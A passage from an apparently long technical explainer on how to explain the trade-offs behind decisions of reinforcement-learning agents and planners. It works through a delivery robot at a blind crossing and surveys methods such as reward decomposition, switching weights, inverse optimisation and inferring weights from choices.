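| Keep speed | +25 | −16 | +9 |
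| Slow | +9 | −4 | +5 |

The robot takes the lane under both policies, but the lane looks dangerous under the first and like a modest saving at a modest risk under the second. The −16 measures the lane's risk for a robot that doesn't slow down, so it would be a poor reason to close the lane to one that does.

The problem is worse if the values were estimated for a policy that the agent no longer follows. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a strategy game in which an agent chose one of four areas to attack, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friends. They trained the agent for 30,000 games with drSARSA, and by the end it still chose one move in ten at random.

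After training, the agent apparently never attacked a friend unless it had no alternative. Yet its value component for damage to friends was strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, because it still included the damage from future random moves that would sometimes hit friends. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia", and only 8 of the 124 people in their study noticed it.

If the exaggeration were equal for every action, it would cancel out of the reward difference. Here it probably didn't, because an action that kept the agent alive longer also gave it more time for these imagined accidents. One participant reported that the agent had assigned a positive value to its own destruction.

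One remedy is to measure the reward components instead of learning them. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs the trained policy forward in a simulator and adds up the rewards by objective and by time. A language model rewrites the reward function to return each component separately, and the agent needs no retraining. The totals describe the policy in use, although they are only as accurate as the simulator.

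Kim and colleagues tested this on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two connected tanks at set levels. At one point, the level in the first tank initially moved away from its target, which looked like a mistake. When the researchers simulated the opposite behaviour, the problem in the first tank disappeared, but a similar one in the second tank got worse, and so did overall control. The agent's original behaviour was therefore a trade-off between the two tanks.

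### Comparing whole plans

A reward difference changes one action, so it can't describe a robot that takes the back lane and also starts slowing down at every crossing. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, compare complete plans instead. Their method applies to planners that minimize a weighted sum of costs:

1. Calculate what the current plan should cost on each objective.
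2. Choose one objective and set a better target for it, such as half as many collisions.
3. Among the plans that meet the target, find the one with the lowest weighted cost on the other objectives. Keep a small weight on the chosen objective, so that the search doesn't accept a plan that is needlessly worse on it.
4. Repeat this for each objective. If no plan improves on the current one, report that it is already the best for that objective.

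Each alternative is Pareto-optimal. Without this requirement, the program could defend its choice by comparing it with an absurdly bad plan.

The search considers only plans that specify a single action in each state. A plan that includes a random choice at a junction might score better, but it is harder to describe, and the robot will make the journey only once.

If the target is too close to the current value, the alternative may be almost identical to the current plan, and a target that is too ambitious may be impossible to meet. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let a plan miss the target at a penalty, as long as it is no worse than the current plan on the chosen objective.

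The program then puts the result into a template. For the delivery robot at the crossing, the explanation would read roughly: "I could lower the chance of a collision from 2% to 0.5% by slowing down instead. However, this would add four seconds to the journey. I decided not to do that because the lower chance of a collision is not worth the delay."

The risk target determines which alternative keeping speed is compared with. With a target of 1%, the alternative is slowing down, which removes three-quarters of the risk and adds four seconds. With a target of 0.2%, it is stopping, which removes 95% of the risk and adds twelve seconds. Keeping speed seems easier to justify when compared with stopping, so an investigator should ask for both comparisons.

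Sukkerd and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a building. It rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. The robot also tries not to intrude on people. A total "intrusiveness" of 3.7 would mean little to anyone, so for objectives like this, the program counts the places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.

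These sentences report only what the planner expected, and the words "not worth" only restate its weights.

### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent's own values alone and train an extra model for each source of reward. Each model, called an influence predictor, learns from the agent's experience during training:

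U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The absolute value makes penalties positive, so U_c measures the strength of a reward's influence, whether good or bad.

These numbers differ from component values because the formula, like HRA, assumes that the agent will head for the source of reward *c*, even if that source is a staircase it always avoids. Suppose falling down the stairs carries a penalty of 1 point and γ is 0.9. The predictor for the stairs is 1 when the agent is one step away, 0.81 at three steps and 0.39 at ten. If the agent always walks past safely, its true expected penalty is zero at all three distances. The predictor therefore measures how near the stairs are rather than how likely the agent is to fall. The predictors also don't add up to the action value.

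To answer a question, the program simulates two paths, one starting with the agent's action and the other with the action the user suggested. It averages each predictor along each path and reports the predictors whose averages differ. In one example, the user asks why the agent went down instead of up, and the program answers that the agent would "fear falling down the stairs" if it went up. This answer is based only on how close the two paths come to the stairs, although its wording suggests an estimate of risk.

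Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the agent's decisions in a simple grid world. They added up the predictors for good outcomes, subtracted those for bad ones, and chose the action with the highest result. The chosen action matched the agent's 72% of the time, or 83% where at least one influence was strong. A classifier trained to combine the predictors reached 76% overall. In the roughly one quarter of cases where the actions differed, an explanation based on the predictors may leave out something that affected the agent's decision.

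### Ranking causes across simulated worlds

On a road, part of the explanation often lies in what other drivers did, which reward components don't show directly. CEMA, a method that Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed for cases like this, looks for both kinds of cause. It needs a model that can simulate how the traffic might develop, and it works as follows:

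1. Go back to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate many ways in which events could have continued. The researchers used 100.
3. Record whether the car took the action in each simulation, what the other vehicles did, and how much reward the car earned on each objective.
4. For each objective, subtract the average reward in simulations without the action from the average in those with it. Rank the objectives by the size of this difference.
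5. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts the action from the other vehicles' behaviour, and rank those behaviours by their weight in the model.

In one test, another car cut in front of the automated car and slowed down, and the automated car changed lanes. CEMA ranked a shorter journey time as the main objective behind the lane change and identified the other car's low speed and braking as causes. When the researchers increased the number of vehicles in this test to 20, giving 180 possible causes, CEMA still found the important ones. Its answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four traffic situations tested.

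The differences can be hard to interpret because the simulations without the action may contain several alternatives. If the delivery robot slowed in half of them and stopped in the other half, keeping speed would show an advantage of 8 on time and a disadvantage of 3.4 on collisions. Compared with slowing alone, the advantage would be 4 and the disadvantage 3. Ranking the differences by size also requires comparable units. Without the weights, the comparison with slowing would be 4 seconds against 0.015 collisions, and time would rank first just because seconds are small units.

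More seriously, the rankings are based on correlations. Suppose the car ahead slows down in half of the simulations. When it does, staying behind it takes 40 seconds and changing lanes takes 30. When it doesn't, staying takes 25 seconds. If the automated car changes lanes only when the other car slows, its journeys average 30 seconds with a lane change and 25 without. Changing lanes appears to add 5 seconds, although it actually saved 10 each time. The same error arises in the clinic whose physicians gave one treatment only to the oldest patients.

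CEMA avoided this mistake in its published tests, but an investigator can rule it out by forcing the car to take each action in the same traffic. CEMA's successor, AXIS, makes this possible. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AXIS uses a language model that queries a driving simulator over several rounds. The model can make a vehicle perform a manoeuvre, add a vehicle or remove one. After each run, it is given what every vehicle did and how much reward the car earned on each objective. After the last round, it writes an explanation.

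If the automated car no longer changes lanes when the slow car is removed, the slow car affected the decision. This result is stronger evidence than a high rank in a list of correlations. AXIS has no equivalent command for changing the automated car's objectives, so it can't test in the same way whether a different weight on time would have kept the car in its lane.

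## Finding the change in weights that would have changed the decision

A reward difference shows that saving four seconds outweighed the added risk of a collision at the blind crossing, but not how close the decision was. To find out, an investigator can calculate the switching weight by raising the weight on collisions until the robot would have chosen another action.

### Calculating the switching weight

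Let *w* be the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one collision. The designers set it to 200. The robot prefers slowing to keeping speed when

4 + 0.005w < 0.02w

which means that *w* must exceed 4/0.015, or about 267. That is a third more than 200. For any two actions, the switching weight is the extra delay divided by the reduction in the chance of a collision. Stopping takes 8 seconds longer than slowing and lowers the chance by another 0.004, so the robot stops only if *w* exceeds 8/0.004 = 2,000.

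| Weight on a collision | Action with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Below 267 s | Keep speed |
| 267 s to 2,000 s | Slow |
| Above 2,000 s | Stop and look |

These weights can also be read as seconds of delay per collision prevented. On average, slowing adds 267 seconds of delay for each collision it prevents, and stopping instead of slowing adds 2,000 seconds for each further collision prevented. With a weight of 200, the robot will not slow down or stop to prevent a collision if doing so adds more than 3 minutes and 20 seconds of delay, which would be hard to defend if collisions injure people.

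The calculation has to include every available action. Comparing stopping only with keeping speed gives a switching weight of 12/0.019, or about 632, but at that weight the robot would slow down, because slowing down scores better than either.

The relevant switching weight also depends on which action would have prevented the collision with the person. If slowing would have been enough, the weight would have had to be only a third higher, but if the vehicle had to stop, the weight would have had to be ten times higher.

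### Only the ratio matters

The robot would also have been on the point of slowing if the designers had left the weight on collisions at 200 and cut the weight on time by a quarter. The penalty for four seconds of delay would then have been 3 points, the same as for the added collision risk. "Safety was underweighted" and "speed was overweighted" are therefore two descriptions of the same finding, and an investigator who reports only one is choosing between them.

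Even the size of the change depends on the description. Researchers often scale weights to sum to 1, and the result then varies with the unit of delay:

| Unit of delay | Collisions' share of the total weight | Share at the switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.1 points |
| Minute | 76.9% | 81.6% | 4.7 points |
| Hour | 5.3% | 6.9% | 1.6 points |

All three rows describe the same robot and the same switch. The share in the top row makes the decision look extremely fragile, and the share in the bottom row makes it seem that the designers hardly cared about collisions. The ratio of the two weights rises by a third in every row, so it is safer to report.

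Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998) warn in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that a weighted sum works without difficulty only when all the criteria share a unit. Otherwise, it amounts to "adding apples and oranges". The robot's designers avoided this problem by converting collisions into seconds, but their conversion rate is the weight in dispute.

The weight multiplies the estimated chance of a collision, so raising every estimate by a third has the same effect on the choice as raising the weight by a third. Finding out which was wrong requires comparing the estimates with actual collision rates.

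### Which objective needs the smallest change

With more than two objectives, an investigator may want to know which weight mattered most. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez developed a rule for this in multi-criteria analysis, the study of choices that involve several criteria, in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (1997). BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP* explains that the most critical criterion is the one whose weight needs the smallest change to alter the ranking. One version of the rule counts only changes that replace the top option, and another counts any change in the ranking. The first suits an agent that acts only on its top choice.

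In BPMSG's example, a buyer choosing between houses gives the neighbourhood 18.8% of the weight in the decision. If that weight fell by 8 percentage points, the second house would overtake the first. The buyer's uncertainty about the weight is only about 1.4 points, so the choice is stable. The same comparison is useful for an agent. If a weight would have to rise by a third to change the agent's decision, that margin is reassuring when the designers can justify the weight to within a tenth, but not when they set it by trial and error.

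The change in one weight that would make two options tie is the gap between their scores divided by their difference on that criterion. At the blind crossing, keeping speed wins by 1 point. A tie would require either raising the weight on collisions by about 67 (1/0.015) or lowering the weight on a second of delay by 0.25 (1/4). Time looks more critical because its weight needs the smaller change. But if the designers had measured delay in hours, the weight on time would have been 3,600 and the required reduction 900, making collisions look more critical.

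The method BPMSG describes avoids this by first normalizing the values so that the options' values on each criterion add up to 1. The normalized values depend on which options are on the list, which can cause a different problem. Triantaphyllou and colleagues retell an example by Belton and Gear in which adding an exact copy of the winning option makes another option win.

Percentage changes avoid both problems. When the delivery robot cut through the car park, the advantages of that route exceeded its disadvantages by 2.5 points. The percentage change in each weight that would have made the two routes equal is 2.5 divided by that objective's contribution:

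| Objective | Advantage of the car park | Change in weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +6 | −42% |
| Battery | +3 | −83% |
| Noise | +0.5 | No positive weight is enough |
| Collisions | −6.5 | +38% |
| Tyre wear | −0.5 | +500% |

The weight on collisions needs the smallest change to alter the decision. But in a comparison of two options, the objective whose weight needs the smallest change is always the one with the largest contribution, which the reward difference already shows. The calculation adds how far that weight would have to move.

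The rule changes one weight at a time, although several could change together. The routes would also become equal if the weight on time fell by 20% and the weight on collisions rose by 20%, or if all five weights changed by about 15%, each in the direction that favours the pavement. Raising the weight on collisions by 38% is the smallest change if size is measured by the total across all weights, but changing all five is the smallest if size is measured by the largest change to any one weight. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the explanation attributes the same decision to one objective or to all five.

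Triantaphyllou and Sánchez applied the same idea to the options' values, which are the agent's own estimates. At the crossing, the robot would have been at the threshold for slowing down if it had estimated the chance of a collision at full speed as 0.025 instead of 0.020. That is an increase of a quarter, whereas the weight on collisions would have had to increase by a third, so the estimate is at least as good a place as the weight to start looking for the fault.

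### Inverse optimisation

A robot planning a route has too many options for an investigator to compare one by one. Inverse optimisation handles such cases. Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision for a given objective. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the reverse process, which finds an objective that would make a given decision optimal or nearly so. When the original objective is known, the usual aim is to change it as little as possible. *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I* (2023) traces this work back to Burton and Toint, who studied the problem for shortest paths.

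Suppose a user asks why a robot took one path rather than another. Let **w** list the cost of every section of the map, and let **x** mark the sections that a path uses with a 1 and the rest with a 0. The total cost of the path is then **w**ᵀ**x**. The inverse problem is to find new costs **w**′ that

minimize ‖**w**′ − **w**‖₁, subject to **w**′ᵀ**x**′ ≤ **w**′ᵀ**x** for every path **x**

where **x**′ is the path the user expected, all costs must be at least zero, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of the changes.

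There are usually too many paths to list. In 2021, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, solved this by adding rivals to the user's path only as they appear:

1. Find the shortest path on the current map and add it to the list of rivals.
2. Find the smallest change to the original map that makes the user's path at least as short as every rival on the list.
3. Find the shortest path on the changed map. If it is the user's path, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the changed map.

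Their method changes the map's labels instead of its costs. Each patch of ground is either easy, at a cost of 1 per metre, or hard, at 8 per metre, and the program looks for the fewest label changes that would make the user's path optimal. In one example on a university campus, the robot walked around a building instead of climbing two staircases. The user's path over the stairs was shorter but cost more because the stairs were labelled hard. It would have been optimal if 14 patches on the stairs had been labelled easy.

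The program answered each of ten such questions in 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. A general search over possible maps was slightly faster for the shortest answers, but it took 49 minutes to find an answer with 14 changes and ran for more than an hour on longer ones.

There was often more than one smallest change. One question had 22 answers, each relabelling 37 patches. The program can list them all, but this may not help users. In a study of 19 people with experience of planning software, participants had to guess which of two paths was faster. The median accuracy was 80% for those who saw one explanation per question and 65% for those who saw all the equally small ones, but the groups were too small to show which approach is better.

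Without the smallest-change rule, there would be even more answers. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) notes that infinitely many cost functions may make an observed path optimal. At the blind crossing, every weight between 267 and 2,000 makes slowing the best choice. Inverse optimisation returns 267 because it is closest to the current weight. Slowing and keeping speed tie at that weight, so it would be a poor setting for the robot's next version.

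This kind of explanation also depends on what the investigator allows to change. *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) applies inverse optimisation to routes in central London, and lets the program change road closures, one-way rules, congestion and speed limits. The program's explanation for not recommending a more direct route was that Endell Street was closed and Long Acre was one-way. The driver's preference for a fast journey stayed the same. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* also combines inverse optimisation with shortest-path search, for off-road vehicles.

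The smallest explanation in such a system can be correct but not one that a driver would expect. When a user asked why the route didn't pass a certain point, the program first gave an explanation with 11 changes to the roads. After trying other routes through the same point, it found an explanation with only four. One of the four changes was closing the Strand, a major street, which would have made the user's route the fastest by blocking a better one.

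These methods can change one street or staircase without changing the rest. An agent's weights are less flexible because each one applies to every decision. Lowering the weight on hard ground from 8 to 4 would affect every staircase on the campus. A few local changes may therefore make a path optimal when no change to the weights could.

### Decisions that no weights would produce

Suppose the robot has a fourth option at the crossing. It can ease off slightly, which takes 3 seconds and carries a 0.010 chance of a collision. This option is Pareto-optimal, because keeping speed is riskier and both slowing and stopping take longer, but no weight makes the robot choose it.

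| Weight on a collision | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of easing off | Cost of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 200 s | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 267 s | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 300 s | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 400 s | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Easing off beats keeping speed only if the weight is above 300, and it beats slowing only if the weight is below 200, so no weight makes it beat both.

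This is because a mixture of the other two actions does better on average than easing off. A robot that slows at two-thirds of crossings and keeps its speed at the rest has the same 0.010 chance of a collision, but its average delay is only 2.67 seconds. A weighted sum can select easing off only if its delay is no longer than 2.67 seconds.

Easing off may still be a good choice. The person at the crossing meets the robot once, and designers may not want a robot that picks its speed at random. A rule that takes the fastest action with at most a 1% chance of a collision would select easing off. Sukkerd and colleagues' method, which sets a target for one objective and minimizes the others, would also find it.

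Suppose a replay shows that easing off would have spared the person, but no switching weight exists. Then a robot that used a weighted sum could not have chosen to ease off, whatever weights its designers chose, and the fault may lie in the form of the objective. An investigator who looked only for a switching weight might wrongly conclude that the robot could not reasonably have acted differently.

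Path planners have a similar limit. Brandão and colleagues found a path on the campus map that no relabelling could make optimal. They explain that this can happen when the user's path is too long or when easy and hard ground differ too little in cost. In such cases, their program explains a nearby path that it can make optimal.

Sometimes the objective has nothing to do with the decision. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) lists other reasons why a robot may not have followed the trajectory a user expected. The trajectory may have involved a collision, the robot's arm may have been too short, or the planner may have failed to find a better trajectory in the time available. In one of the paper's simulations, the planner missed the route the user had in mind when it had 10 seconds but found a similar one when it had 30, so a new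 set of weights would not have been a good explanation for the missed route.

### One decision, a new plan or a new agent

The claim "with different weights, the robot would have acted differently" can refer to several calculations. The quickest applies the new weights to the values the agent already has. This is accurate at the blind crossing, where the figures cover everything that matters, but it can be wrong if the decision affects later ones.

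The back lane, for example, saves 25 seconds but adds four blind crossings. If the robot keeps its speed at those crossings, the lane adds 0.08 expected collisions. But a robot with a weight above 267 would slow down at them, so the lane would save only 9 seconds and add 0.02 expected collisions. The robot would therefore keep using the lane until the weight reached 9/0.02 = 450. Calculating the switching weight without this change in speed gives 25/0.08, or about 313, which is too low.

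| Calculation | Weight at which the robot avoids the lane |
|---|---|
| Reweight the existing values | 313 s |
| Plan again with the new weight | 450 s |

At a weight of 350, the first calculation predicts that the robot will avoid the lane, but it would actually take the lane and drive more carefully. Planning again gives the right answer when the planner's model of the world is accurate.

Some systems let users request a new plan. Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, describe a robot whose user can switch its objective from the shortest route to the safest. On their small map, the shortest route runs through a crowded passage and the safest one goes around it. The two plans make the trade-off visible, but because they represent extreme preferences, they don't show whether a slight increase in the weight on safety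 would have changed the route.

A new weight also changes every similar decision. If the robot had slowed at this crossing, it would have lost four seconds. If its designers raise the weight to 300, it will slow at every crossing with the same figures. Over 10,000 crossings, this adds about 11 hours of delay and prevents an expected 150 collisions. That may well be worthwhile, but the designers need these totals to judge it, and they can't get them from a single accident.

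If the agent learned by trial and error, retraining it with different objective weights is the only way to fully determine whether they would have changed its decision, because they would also have changed which actions it tried during training. The result may vary between training runs.

### Editing what a driving agent learned from

*D'BEAST*, by Irfan, Khatim and Arief, describes a method that falls between reweighting an agent's values and retraining it. The researchers edit part of the saved record of the agent's training, then recalculate what the agent would have learned from the edited record.

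The agent drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds it combines one of three steering commands with throttle, coasting or braking. It earns reward for progress and a bonus of 50 for reaching the goal. It loses 100 points for leaving the road, which ends the episode, and 1 point for each minor hazard, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to yield to a pedestrian. The agent stores its action values in a table, and the training log contains every update to that table.

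A bad experience is an update in which a collision, a departure from the road or a minor hazard occurred. The researchers replay the log in its original order, from the same starting table and with the same step sizes, under three conditions:

- **FULL** keeps everything and reproduces the trained agent exactly.
- **SKIP** leaves out the bad experiences.
- **NEUTRALIZE** keeps the bad experiences but removes their penalties. If the car left the road, the episode still ends there.

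NEUTRALIZE therefore resembles setting the weight on these hazards to zero, with the difference that the change passes through the learning process. Training had six stages, each starting from the table that the previous one produced. The researchers edited one stage at a time and tested each version from 40 starting positions:

| Training stage | Goals reached by FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
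| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, the agent never reached the goal when either its bad experiences or just their penalties were removed. In two earlier stages, removing only the penalties did far more damage than removing the experiences entirely. This is because an update without its penalty still credits the action with the progress it earned, which can make a dangerous action look attractive.

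The researchers also looked for the experiences behind particular decisions, using 47 situations shortly before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed in which the trained agent would have acted differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralization would change the trained agent's choice. For 25 of the decisions, a single experience was enough.

They checked these explanations with three tests:

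- **Does the agent switch to the foil?** It chose the failing agent's action, and not some third action, in 46 of the 47 cases.
- **Are these experiences special?** Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. This is weak support, because an update in a table has little effect on distant states. Removing ordinary experiences of the foil in the same state changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed.
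- **Does the decision affect the drive?** A failing agent drove up to the decision, and then the trained agent took over. It reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs. Without the experiences in question, it failed in all nine. In the other six runs, the handover came too late to avoid leaving the road.

One decision shows why it matters to separate an experience from its penalty. Approaching a junction, the trained agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, it had driven straight on in the same state and left the road.

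| Version of episode 435 in the log | Advantage of steering left and braking |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.14 |
| Penalty removed | 0.48 |
| Experience removed | −1.49 |

The experience shifted the comparison by 7.63 points, of which the penalty contributed 5.66, or about three-quarters. The penalty was not the only reason the agent braked, because leaving the road also ended the episode and cut off all the reward the agent could have earned further on. Without the penalty, the agent would still have braked, though by a narrow margin, so a lower penalty for this event would not have changed the decision. Removing the whole experience does reverse it.

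The calculations are exact for the edited log, but they don't show how a retrained agent would behave. An agent without penalties would have explored differently, and the rule-based teacher that sometimes took over in training would have intervened at other times. The bad experiences also made up 14% to 32% of the updates in each stage. The researchers didn't remove equally many ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the damage may come from having less training rather than from losing those particular experiences.

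Many of the agent's choices on the full task were close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so small groups of experiences can easily change them. The trained agent also reached the situation being explained in only 38 of 140 cases, so most of the explanations concern what it would have done on another agent's path. Each stage was trained only once. Exact replay works only for agents that store their values in a table. In a neural network, each update affects the values of many states, so answering the same question would require an approximate method.

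### Asking for a behaviour instead of a weight

People who dislike an agent's behaviour often know what they want it to do but not which weights would achieve it. *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) lets them state the behaviour they want in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time, such as "eventually collect the treasure" or "always stay away from cliffs". The program looks for policies that satisfy this preference and otherwise stay close to the original policy.

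Lequen and colleagues treat closeness to the original policy and each preference as separate objectives. A new policy earns 1 point whenever it takes the same action as the original and loses 5 whenever it doesn't. It earns 1 point for fulfilling an "eventually" preference and loses 1 for breaking an "always" preference. They did not combine these objectives into one weighted score, because users may not know their own weights and each set of weights would produce only one compromise. Their algorithm instead searches for a range of Pareto-optimal policies in a single training run. Because it doesn't rely on a weighted sum, such a search can also find compromises that no weights would select, such as easing off at the crossing.

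On one map, the original policy took the shortest path along the cliffs without collecting the treasure. Given preferences for collecting the treasure and for staying safe, the program returned four policies: the original, one for each preference, and one that satisfied both but departed furthest from the original. On another map, where the treasure lay beside a cliff, the program returned only three policies, so the user could see that the two preferences were incompatible there.

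In a third example, a waiter serves two tables and later clears them. The original policy took 27 steps and left both tables dirty at the same time. When the user asked for this never to happen, the program found a policy that avoided it and finished two steps sooner. The original policy, which the researchers had deliberately made inefficient, was worse on both speed and clean tables, so there was no trade-off between them, and it would have been wrong to attribute the dirty tables to a heavy weight on speed.

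The experiments were small, with at most 576 states and no chance events. The program also needs the agent's complete policy, not just a record of one journey, to work out how the agent would continue after a detour. Agreement with the original actions is an imperfect proxy for the original purpose, since a policy can match most of those actions and still fail at the task. The method doesn't use the agent's rewards or action values, so it works when these are unknown, but it can't recover the weights that led to the original behaviour.

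## Inferring the trade-off when no weights are written down

The switching weight at the blind crossing was easy to calculate because the delivery robot's designers had written down that a collision counts as 200 seconds of delay. Many agents have no such number. Their objectives may be in a neural network trained on people's ratings, in the habits of a human expert, or in a language model's instructions and training. An investigator then has to infer the trade-off from the scores the system assigns or the choices it makes.

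### Comparing the scores of two paths

Reward learning uses people's judgements or demonstrations to train a network to score behaviour. The network gives each step a single number and has no explicit list of objectives. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such networks with pairs of paths. Each pair contains part of a path the agent took and an altered path from the same starting state, with the average reward per step for both. In the paper's example, a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. The network may penalize swerving itself or being close to the other lane. This pair can't show which, but a second pair in which the car swerves the other way might.

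Score differences can also reveal a weight. Suppose a network learns from customers' ratings to score the delivery robot's trips. Slowing for four seconds lowers a trip's total score by 0.2, and hitting someone lowers it by 10. Each second of slowing lowers the score by 0.05, so hitting someone counts as much as 10/0.05 = 200 seconds of slowing. As before, only the ratio matters. The calculation needs total scores, because an average per step can hide the effect of a longer trip.

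A network may also apply different weights in different places. If the penalty for slowing for four seconds is only 0.1 on a quiet street, a collision there counts as much as 400 seconds of slowing.

Wehner and colleagues use six criteria to choose which pairs to show:

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two scores |
| Proximity | Paths with similar positions and actions |
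| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown, for example in length or starting time |
| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | An altered path that scores well, since a trained agent would be more likely to take it |
| Sparsity | Short paths |

The printed formula for state importance seems to have the wrong sign, because taken literally it favours states in which the policy is undecided. Validity also conflicts with proximity and sparsity, since longer and less similar paths tend to differ more in score. The program scales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and adds them up with weights, so someone has to choose a trade-off between the criteria in order to explain the unknown one. The researchers tried 30 random sets of weights and kept the set whose pairs a learner learned the most from.

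Two methods generated the altered paths. The simpler one departs from the original path for three steps and then lets the agent's policy continue, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. The other adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, and builds the path one action at a time. Before each action, it simulates ten continuations, rates the pair that each would produce, and picks the action with the best results. Both methods try every state on the original path as a starting point and keep the best pair. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair and the simpler method about 5.

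The test took place in a simulated burning building, where the true reward was 10 points for each person rescued and 1 point for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. A network learned its own version of this reward from 1,000 demonstrations. A second network, standing in for a human reader, trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the scores of paths it had not seen. It learned the most from pairs produced by the tree search and much less from randomly generated pairs. The correlation between its predictions and the actual scores was at most 0.60, which even at best leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

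This result is weak evidence about human readers. Nobody would study 800 pairs, but a person might learn more from each one. The test also measured how well the learner predicted scores, not whether it could work out that one rescue was worth ten steps with the extinguisher.

### Why many weights fit the same choices

When an investigator can observe only an agent's choices, each choice gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. If the robot keeps its speed at the blind crossing, its weight on a collision must be below 267 seconds. If it slows, the weight must be between 267 and 2,000 seconds, and that choice alone can't narrow the range further.

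Watching the robot at 10,000 identical crossings would give the same inequality each time, but a different crossing can narrow the range. Suppose the robot keeps its speed here but slows at another crossing, where slowing takes two seconds and reduces the risk by the same amount. Its weight must then be above 2/0.015, or about 133, so the two choices place the weight between about 133 and 267.

An observer can't always infer each of an agent's weights from its choices. If every route that saves time also saves battery in the same proportion, a robot's choices reveal only the combined weight of the two. An observer also can't tell from choices alone whether the robot gives collisions a heavy weight or overall considers them highly probable.

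### Recovering a doctor's priorities

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, infer weights from medical records. They assume that a doctor acts as if comparing the predicted results of each treatment. For a cancer patient, the reward for treatment *a* might be

R(h,a) = w₁ · (expected tumour size) + w₂ · (expected side effects)

Here *h* is the patient's history, and both expectations are for the next step if the doctor chooses *a*. Both weights are negative because doctors want less of each quantity. If w₁ is larger in magnitude than w₂, the doctor treats aggressively.

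The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the records to predict what each treatment would do, correcting for the fact that doctors chose treatments according to the patient's history.
2. Start with random weights and find the treatment policy that is best under them.
3. Compare the outcomes that this policy should produce over time with those in the doctors' records.
4. Adjust the weights to favour whatever the doctors achieved and the policy did not, then return to step 2.

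The researchers first tested their method on a simulated doctor with weights of −0.3 on tumour size and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, its estimates came closest to these weights. A version that used only the patient's current condition failed to recover them. Another version used the full history but did not correct for how the doctor had chosen treatments, and its estimates varied much more between runs.

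They then applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The resulting policy matched 83% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70% to 78% for the other methods.

Bica and colleagues point out that these weights agree with medical guidelines. But doctors who prescribe antibiotics for a fever usually want to cure an infection, and the fever is their evidence of one. A large weight on temperature could therefore mean that doctors use it as a warning sign, rather than that their goal is to lower it. The researchers claim only that this reward describes how doctors effectively behave, not that doctors calculate anything like it. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and recovery, and that the weights stay the same over time.

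### Choosing more informative comparisons

Records contain only the choices that happened to arise, but if the investigator can ask questions, a program can look for the comparisons that would reveal the most. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that is learning a user's preferences.

CRED keeps a belief about the weights, which is a probability for each possible set. It draws varied sets of weights from this belief and works out which path the robot would take if each were correct. Then it shows the user the two paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. The user's answer updates the belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the user prefers path A to path B with probability

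e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the weighted score of a path. A user who finds the paths almost equally good may pick either one, so a single answer never completely rules out a set of weights.

CRED also changes the surroundings. Suppose the delivery robot's weight on a collision could be 300 or 400. At the blind crossing, the robot would slow down under either weight, so a comparison there can't distinguish between them. If slowing down took five seconds instead of four, the switching weight would be 5/0.015, or about 333, so the robot would keep its speed with a weight of 300 and slow down with a weight of 400. CRED searches for such situations automatically, for example by changing the ground surface on a map or moving the objects on a table.

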